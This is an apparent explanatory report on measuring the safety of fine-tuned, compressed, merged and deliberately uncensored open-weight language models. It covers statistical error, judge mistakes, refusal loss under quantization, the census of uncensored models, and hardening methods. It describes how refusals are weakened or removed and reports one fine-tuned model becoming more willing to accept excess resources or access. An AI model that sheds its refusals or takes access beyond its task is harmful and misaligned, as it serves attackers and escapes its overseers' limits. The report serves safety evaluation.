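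$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.041 \times 0.959 + 0.055 \times 0.945}{2400}} \approx 0.0062$$

The 95% interval for the 1.4-point increase extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 0.2 to 2.6 points. The variant is probably more toxic than its parent on prompts like these, but the true increase could be negligible or more than half of the parent's rate.

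Yet the Oxford team's own Bayesian analysis found no credible difference between the two models. Both findings can be true because the analysis estimates the centre of each model's scores, which mostly reflects the harmless outputs. Its method, from Kruschke's *Bayesian estimation supersedes the t test* (2013), treats the few toxic outputs as outliers. If the scores of 1.4% of a model's outputs rose from 0.01 to 0.95 and the rest stayed the same, its toxicity rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points, but the estimated centre would hardly move.

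The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. In the Bayesian comparison on the 1,000 severe prompts, the German variant was credibly less toxic than its parent. But the counts were 57 for the variant and 72 for the parent, a difference of −1.5 points with an interval from −3.7 to +0.7, which includes zero. A slight shift among hundreds of harmless scores could produce a credible difference without making abuse any rarer. The count is more useful to someone worried about abusive output.

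Treating the samples as independent also wastes information, because both models received the same prompts. Some prompts draw abuse from almost any model, and these tell us nothing about the difference between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the variant was toxic, and $c$ the number on which only the parent was. Then

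$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The published percentages imply 99 toxic outputs for the parent and 133 for the Chinese variant, so $b - c = 34$, but they aren't enough to calculate $b$ and $c$ separately. If 50 prompts drew toxic output from both models, then $b = 83$ (variant only) and $c = 49$ (parent only), and the interval narrows to between 0.5 and 2.4 points. With 80 such prompts, it narrows to between 0.7 and 2.1.

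The subsets of 100 prompts are much weaker evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave toxic responses to 9 of the 100 religion prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. If a parent model's rate on such a subset is 4%, the variant's rate would have to be about 15% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even the rise from 7% to 15% on the gender prompts after Meta tuned Llama-2 could be chance, since the interval for the change just includes zero.

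Auditors who test many variants also get more false alarms. With twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 46% even if no model has changed. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by twelve. If the counts are treated as independent samples, four of the twelve community variants still differ significantly from their listed parents after this correction: the uncensored Llama-2, both Gemma-2B variants and Moxoff's Phi-3. All four became more toxic. The Chinese variant no longer differs significantly, although its increase was slightly larger than the customer-support Gemma's 1.3 points. Gemma's increase is still significant because it started at only 1.1%, and sampling error is smaller at such low rates.

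The uncensored Llama-2's increase in harmful output exceeds sampling error only if the model was fine-tuned from Meta's chat model. Compared with the pretrained model, the increase is 0.8 points, well within sampling error.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) presents a single statistical model that accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons, which would suit audits like this one.

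### Repeated runs, seeds and settings

Most compliance tests let the model answer with some randomness, which adds a second source of error. Fine-tuning is also partly random. The random seed sets the order of the training examples, among other things, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

Fraser and colleagues measured both effects. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination. They saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints, and the experiment with self-generated answers added 50 more. They tested the models at temperatures 0 and 0.7 on SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark of 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories.

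In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs had a compliance rate of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, at temperature 0.7. Some of this spread comes from randomness in the answers rather than the training seed. If the five seeds had produced identical models, their scores would still have spread by up to about 4.6 points on average. (A rate near 0.78 on 440 requests has a standard error of at most 2 points, and the expected range of five normal draws is 2.33 standard errors.) A spread of 9 points suggests that the models really differed, though this was the largest of 20 spreads at that temperature.

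Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, and these generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original models. Asked for a cruel message about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote racist abuse in another.

Despite this variation, every combination of model and original dataset produced a substantially higher compliance rate than the parent model's. That result held across seeds and temperatures, but part of the increase could come from models learning to follow instructions at all, because the paper's links for Mistral and Llama lead to the pretrained versions.

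GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied less often after the team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. The service runs its own safety evaluation and may add other protections, so this result is weak evidence about open-weight models.

Temperature had a modest effect. Llama's average compliance rate was always higher at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed might have concluded the opposite. Mistral's average rate showed no clear difference.

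Testing at temperature 0 doesn't fully stop a model's answers from varying. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A test with one answer per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A model that fulfils a request 40% of the time at its normal temperature may always refuse it at 0, so a precise score at 0 can be misleading about normal use.

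It is better to average several answers per prompt. In an example where questions vary evenly in difficulty, Miller calculates that averaging two answers instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging. With both, 2 to 4 points are typically enough.

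Someone who downloads a variant wants to know how that model behaves, so it doesn't matter to them how other training seeds would have turned out. But a claim that Dolly, LoRA or medical data makes models less safe needs several training runs with different seeds. Most of the controlled experiments on harmless data used only one or a few.

A test setting can also hide a real change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would accept more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the safe answer about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it did so 30 points less often. The standard test, run with reasoning on, would miss this change,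 which would affect users who turn reasoning off to save time.

### One-letter answers that a judge calls unsafe

More prompts and more runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a judge that consistently misreads a variant's replies. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this.

They argue that safety researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas someone making a variant for a purpose would choose the settings that work best for that purpose. So they picked tasks with answers that a program can check, and measured accuracy along with safety. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen instruct models on Alpaca, GSM8K and three other harmless datasets: Science10k (worked answers to science questions), ARC (multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers) and BoolQ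 (true-or-false questions). They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA configurations and five epochs.

The safety test combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Meta's Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was harmful. This table gives the share of harmful responses before fine-tuning and for the most accurate checkpoint on each task:

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | BoolQ | ARC |
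|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

The researchers read the replies and found that the models had learned to answer everything in the format of the training data. This helps explain why both Qwen models look dangerous in the ARC column after training on science questions for schoolchildren. A Qwen3-4B trained on ARC mostly answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. When a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence, a Llama-3.1-8B trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard also labelled unsafe.

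The judge wrongly counts a single-letter reply to a harmful request as a loss of safety, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime and the variant has actually lost the ability to hold a conversation. The researchers think this happens because the judge's training data included few such exchanges. The low figure for Qwen3-4B on BoolQ may be just as meaningless, because a model that answers "True" or "False" to everything hasn't learned to refuse.

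Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of replies as a warning sign. For a reply of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ comes from a separate language model, in this case the old and small GPT-2. High values mean that the text is unlike ordinary writing. For Qwen3-4B, the measured harm rose with perplexity. But a fluent reply on the wrong subject has low perplexity, so this check can miss some failures. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) instead has a language model score each reply's coherence from 0 to 100, and counts those above 50 as coherent.

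On average across datasets and settings, the rate of harmful responses stayed about the same for both 8B models, fell for Qwen3-4B, and rose only for Llama-3.2-1B. The improvement in Qwen3-4B is probably real, because its rate also fell by 18.6 points after training on GSM8K and 12.9 after training on Science10k, where the models learned to write out full answers. Its rate started at 27%, so it had far more room to improve than the other three models.

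### Different judges and different prompts

The same team also scored the Alpaca variants with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which checks whether a reply fulfils the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can answer a dubious request in a harmless way. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance rose overall.

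The choice of measure may explain much of an apparent conflict with the 2025 results, at least for Llama-3.2-1B. Fraser and colleagues found that more epochs left compliance the same or made it worse, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. The two studies also used different learning rates and batch sizes.

Even with the same judge, the choice of prompts can reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on 500 clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. A maker who ran only one of these tests could honestly report an improvement or a decline, depending on which one.

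The measured harmful rate also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the same judging instructions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. It was always the highest, but its lead over GPT-4.1 was 10 points with one version and 32 with another. Models with similar rates sometimes changed places. Rates varied by far the most for copyright requests, with a range of 39.6 points, and were zero in the harassment category with every version.

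Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison, provided they are the same for both models. A little algebra shows how far this is true. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and the measured change between parent and variant is $(s-f)(p_2-p_1)$. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true increase of 20 points would appear as 17. Constant errors make a change look smaller, but they can't create one. The one-letter replies break the condition, because $f$ is much higher for the variant than for its parent. If Qwen3-4B gave only one-letter answers after ARC, its true harmful rate was zero and the 48.7% consisted entirely of false alarms.

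A second judge can help to reveal such cases, but simple agreement between judges is a misleading statistic. Two judges who each label 5% of replies unsafe at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the two random judges it is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends such corrected measures. It also found language models generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Judges may therefore be least reliable for some of the specialist variants that companies want to make.

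### Which earlier findings survive

The evidence is strong that fine-tuning on harmless data can badly weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues measured an increase of almost 16 points in harmful responses from Llama-2 after one epoch on Alpaca, which is far beyond sampling error for 330 requests. He and colleagues found that list formatting had an effect of more than 40 points, averaged over five runs. More recently, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 points with reasoning off. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell by 19 points. Kaplan used only 35 requests, so the Llama result is about at the limit of what the test could reliably detect, and he had not planned either comparison in advance.

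The toxicity increases that the Oxford study found after fine-tuning on Dolly are also too large for sampling error alone to explain. The smallest of the five, for Phi-3.5-mini, was 2.5 points, with an interval of about 1.2 to 3.8. The researchers trained each model only once, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary with another training seed.

Among the community variants, Guanaco's drop in toxic outputs on the 400 prompts about social groups is also much too large to be sampling error, even though its overall toxicity rate hardly changed.

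Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model much less safe, depending on the model, the data and the settings, but the evidence does not support the claim that it generally does so. Taraghi and colleagues found an average loss of safety too small to be statistically significant. Both 8B models in the 2026 experiment ended about as safe as they began, and Qwen3-4B became safer.

Most of the smaller differences in Han and Takahashi's audit are also weak evidence of real change, given how often their judges disagreed. Their scores for general ability help in interpreting some of the larger differences. The function-calling variant of Qwen3-1.7B kept nearly all of its general ability, so broken output probably doesn't explain its large safety gain. The 8B variant trained on "harm data" lost so much general ability that its small safety gain could easily come from replies that no longer make sense.

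### A before-and-after test

A maker who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed a model's safety can avoid most of these errors with a fairly simple test:

1. Confirm which model the variant came from, and give both models the same prompts, system prompt, numerical precision and length limit. If possible, run them on the same server. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points when the same model ran on different servers.
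2. Run the parent twice. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and a change of similar size in the variant means little.
3. Collect several answers to each prompt at the temperature people will use, and average them by prompt. If the model can reason before it answers, test it with reasoning on and off. To draw conclusions about a dataset or method, also train with several seeds. A second fine-tune of the same size without the suspicious examples would show whether those examples caused the change.
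4. Use two judges, one for compliance and one for harmfulness, with the same instructions for both models. Read a sample of the replies, especially those on which the judges disagree.
5. Check coherence before interpreting either score. Report meaningless replies separately, since they are neither refusals nor harmful answers.
6. Give results by category as well as overall, and include harmless requests to detect over-refusal.
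7. Report the paired difference with a 95% interval. If the test contains several versions of the same question, treat them as one question when calculating the interval.

The number of prompts a test needs depends on the smallest change that matters. Detecting a rise in compliance from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 430 different requests if the analysis doesn't pair the models' answers to each request, and usually fewer if it does. Kaplan's 35 requests were enough to reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so finding no difference with such a small set is weak evidence of safety.

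SORRY-Bench has only ten requests per category, so one changed answer moves a category's rate by ten points. Category scores are still useful because they can show changes that the overall score hides. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score barely moved after training on harmful advice, while the score on questions about self-interest fell by about 18 points. When he retested that category with new questions, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a category because its first result was large, so a surprising category result needs a second test with new prompts.

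## Compressed copies, merges and uncensored versions

The results of a before-and-after test apply only to the weights the maker tested, but many users run different weights. Somebody may have compressed the variant to fit on a laptop, or merged it with another model, and published the result under a new name. Either step can accidentally change the model's safety. Other people remove refusals on purpose, and their versions are also compressed and merged.

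Compressed copies are common. A scan from 26 November 2026 found 226,310 repositories in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). That was about 7% of all public models on Hugging Face.

### Rounding the weights

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces the weights with small whole numbers, and each group of weights shares a scale factor $s$. In a simple version with $b$ bits per weight,

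$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat w_i = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the original weight and $\hat w_i$ the value the model uses afterwards. Take a group of four weights: 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. At 4 bits the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, so $s$ is 0.10. The weight 0.31 becomes 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, and 0.04 becomes zero. The last column of the table gives the group's output if all four inputs are 1.

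| Precision | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 8 bits | 0.700 | 0.309 | −0.121 | 0.039 | 0.926 |
| 4 bits | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 bits | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Storing each parameter in 4 bits introduces errors but shrinks a model with seven billion parameters from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, plus a little for the scale factors.

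If a model is almost equally likely to open its reply with "I cannot" and with "Sure", a small rounding error can decide between them, and the rest of the reply usually follows from the opening. Rounding has no built-in tendency to make a model comply.

AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, limit the damage from compression. AWQ protects the most influential weights, while GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet compressed to compensate for errors in those it has. Both use sample text to estimate which errors matter. If that text contains no harmful requests, neither method specifically protects refusals.

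### Safety after compression

Moderate compression often has little effect on harmful output. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of them at full precision and 7.8% at 4 bits. At 2 bits, with a different compression method, it gave unsafe answers to 13.5%, and the share of gibberish or repetitive answers rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. A version whose maker had deliberately removed refusals gave unsafe answers to 37.0%.

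*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared more formats on six models, each with seven billion parameters or fewer. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate for each format, in either direction, as measured by a judge model.

| Format | Models | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 2.7 |
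| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 |

Most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 220, so a change of 2.7 points is probably about six answers and could easily be noise. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are far too large to be noise. On a second measure, refusal fell by at least 10 points in seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, while their text quality scores stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, so a check of text quality alone would have missed the problem.

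In the most extreme cases, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by more than 60 points on the second measure, while quality scores rose by more than 8 points. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much. The software or prompt format may also have differed between these copies and the baseline, which would exaggerate the effect of compression.

Three somewhat larger models did not show such a collapse in English. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, applied five methods, including AWQ and GPTQ, to Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Apart from one combination that broke the model, compliance with a set of harmful English requests changed by between −1.0 and +2.7 points. Other languages fared worse. These are the changes in the share of safe replies after GPTQ, on another set of harmful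 requests:

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |

Some of the lost points may come from nonsense rather than harmful answers, since the researchers put irrelevant replies in a separate category. The GPTQ copy of Llama was clearly damaged in other ways, because its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. Still, an English-only test would have missed most of the change in Qwen.

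Gemma-7B compressed with a method called SmoothQuant produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two classifiers scored 100% of its replies as harmful. Llama Guard made the same kind of error when it labeled one-letter answers unsafe.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench, and a similar problem affects the results for the smaller one. At 4 bits, the measured compliance rate of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of replies stuck in repetitive loops also rose, from 3.1% to 42.0%. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, stayed coherent. It complied with 14.7% of requests at full precision, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with a plainer 4-bit method. With 300 requests, none of these differences clearly exceeds sampling error. On a separate test of willingness to deceive, the plainer method raised the rate from 42.7% to 53.7%,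 which is probably a real change.

No single 4-bit method is safest for every model. Kharinaev and colleagues used a judge model to score answers to the same 1,067 questions. They found that QUIK, which leaves some influential weights unrounded, did not reduce Llama's safety, while AWQ reduced it by 3.6 points. For Mistral-7B, QUIK reduced safety by 8.4 points and AWQ by only 1.7.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but three of the four methods it tests also train the model while compressing it. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests at full precision. After QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on top of compressed weights, it complied with 42.3%, even though the training examples were harmless. The rate was almost as high with milder, 8-bit compression (41.7%), so the training probably caused most of the increase. The reported rate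 for AWQ, which involves no training, is 42.4%, but that test used unusual sampling settings under which the uncompressed model already complied with 29.8% of requests.

Who makes the copy also matters. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether compressed models could still define words. One popular 4-bit format caused no loss in models with at least a billion parameters, except in one packager's copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 5%. The paper also warns that people can publish unusable 2-bit copies without any notice. It measured vocabulary, not safety, but a user who sees "4-bit" in a file name evidently doesn't know exactly what they are getting.

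All of these experiments on accidental change started from models that developers had released. The same rounding could affect a community variant differently if its refusals are already weaker, so someone who publishes a compressed variant can't rely on results for the parent model.

### Merging an instruct model with its pretrained version

People merge models to combine their strengths. The simplest merge is a weighted average of every pair of corresponding weights:

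$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_1 + a\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two models, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the second model's share of the merge. If a weight is 0.20 in the first model and 0.30 in the second, then $a = 0.9$ gives a merged weight of 0.29. Both models must have the same architecture, and they usually descend from the same pretrained model.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) notes that earlier discussions of safety mostly concern contamination, in which a merge inherits harmful behaviour from an unsafe component. The person merging may not know that the component is unsafe. But a merge can also lose safety when both components come straight from the developer.

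Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruct models with their pretrained versions to improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Instruct models tend to be overconfident, and mixing in some of the pretrained weights reduces this.

They also ran two safety-related tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, on merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. ToxiGen is a toxicity benchmark on which a higher score means a safer model. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, and a higher score indicates more of this knowledge.

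| Instruct share $a$ | Gemma, toxicity safety | Gemma, hazardous knowledge | Qwen, toxicity safety | Qwen, hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The toxicity score fell steeply at the first step away from the instruct model, when pretrained weights made up only a tenth of the mix. Gemma's score dropped 28 points, about two thirds of the gap between its instruct and pretrained versions. Qwen's dropped by slightly more than the whole gap, to just below the pretrained model's score. Hazardous knowledge scores stayed within a range of about 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen.

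Someone choosing a merge by its abilities might well pick one of these. At $a = 0.9$, the Gemma merge scored 41.4% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for the instruct model, and followed instructions almost as well (76.2% against 77.1%).

The drop in the toxicity score is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues say ToxiGen measures the toxicity a model generates, but the standard version in the evaluation software they used asks whether a given statement is hateful. If they ran that version, the merges became worse at recognizing hate but did not necessarily produce more of it. Gemma's constant score of 43.2 from $a = 0$ to $a = 0.3$ would fit a model that gives the same answer to every question. The sweep shows that a small change in the mix can have a large effect, but neither test measures the compliance rate, so the results don't show how many harmful requests the merges would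 fulfil.

### The supply of deliberately uncensored models

People who make uncensored models want them to comply with more requests, and they usually succeed. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 such models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some versions with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as ones with 70 billion. Han and Takahashi found much smaller changes in their uncensored variants, but they had instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests. Toxicity doesn't necessarily rise with compliance, and it didn't in one of the two uncensored models in the Oxford study.

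The most detailed census is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. No human checked a sample of the labels, so the error rate is unknown.

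Makers published about 89 originals a month until the end of October 2025. A tool that automates the removal of refusals came out around then, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Most makers (61%) published only one model. Copying is far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes requests from users.

Other counts differ because they use different definitions, so the total is unclear, but the number of uncensored models is clearly growing. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, gives a count of more than 6,000 models made by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already identified 11,598 uncensored models of all kinds by spring 2025.

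10a Labs also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of all applications, while cybersecurity tools and document processing accounted for 16% each. These percentages are shares of projects and don't measure how much each type is used.

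Developers seem to choose whatever is easy to install. The growth in applications began in mid-2025, before the surge in uncensored models. Forty-three percent of the projects mention Ollama, a service for downloading and running models locally, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

### Why copies outlast the original

A compressed copy contains a complete set of weights, so it runs without the original. If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, the copies on other accounts and the files people have already downloaded still work.

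The census contains about 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but some makers' models have far more. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals. Only 24% of makers also publish copies, so removing a maker's account usually leaves the copies in place.

Action against the largest copying accounts would have more effect, at least on Hugging Face. The second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected data. The company writes that those copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many it could still find.

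Other sites may still host files that Hugging Face has removed. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five models that contained malicious code, including some advertised as uncensored. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by then, and Faisal reports that one copy was still available on Ollama.

### Hugging Face's handling of uncensored models

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether this covers a model that simply no longer refuses requests. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July with tags such as "uncensored".

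In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Another version by the same maker stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other accounts that were marketed for cyberattacks also remained available. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

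Stokel-Walker cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed.

Only 16.5% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified were marked as not suitable for all audiences. Most uncensored models do have a name or tags that identify them as uncensored, so people who download them know that the maker removed the refusals. But people who download a badly compressed copy of an ordinary instruct model get no such indication.

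### Reasons for using uncensored models

Security researchers use uncensored models to study attacks and look for vulnerabilities, work that an ordinary instruct model may refuse to help with. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that police could use an uncensored model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Others object to the refusals themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate".

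The WYSU page also reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack, and that users of a cybercrime forum discussed removing a model's refusals so they could use it for scam calls. The evidence is anecdotal because the models run on people's own computers, where nobody can observe most of their use.

For the same reason, there is little evidence for Weidmann's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports the claim from the Transformer article. The application census neither confirms nor refutes it, since a tool for finding vulnerabilities can serve a defender or an attacker. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that such models help defenders but sees obvious risks in distributing them freely. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games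 technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make refusals easier to remove, wants a middle ground between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions. According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to study how users could customize a model without removing all of its safeguards.

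## Keeping or restoring safety when a model is fine-tuned

Many people who make variants do not want to remove refusals and would keep them if that took little effort. A developer can try to make refusals harder to disturb before releasing the weights. The maker of a variant can protect them during fine-tuning. Afterward, the maker or anyone who downloads the variant can try to restore them.

Much of this research concerns companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Such data may contain harmful answers, so the experiments often mix some in, which researchers call poisoning. This makes the test harder than it would be with only harmless data. But the company runs the training and can use any protection it likes, while nobody can make someone who has downloaded the weights use one.

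### Safety tuning that is harder to disturb

Ordinary safety tuning makes refusals probable at one setting of the weights, without checking what happens at nearby settings. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added a short stage that does check. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as follows:

1. Train for 100 steps on safety data in the usual way.
2. Disturb one layer at a time, with random noise and with rounding, and select the layers where this raises the safety loss most.
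3. Pick a random direction $v$ in the weights of those layers and measure the safety loss $f$ a small distance $\beta$ to either side. Move towards the side with the lower loss, then repeat with a new direction.

With learning rate $\eta$, each move in step 3 is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\frac{f(\theta+\beta v) - f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Over many random directions, this lowers the average loss near $\theta$, so a small disturbance should do less damage. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. In the last column, the weights and internal activations use only 4 bits each.

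| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety tuning | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| After the extra stage | 7.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety tuning. The extra stage contributed 2.3 points, or about seven answers if the test had 300 prompts, which is probable judging by the percentages. It increased training time by only about 13% and left general accuracy unchanged.

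Liu and colleagues tested the model against noise and compression but not against fine-tuning, which is probably harder to withstand. Fine-tuning can move the weights directly in the direction that weakens refusals, whereas a random step in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction.

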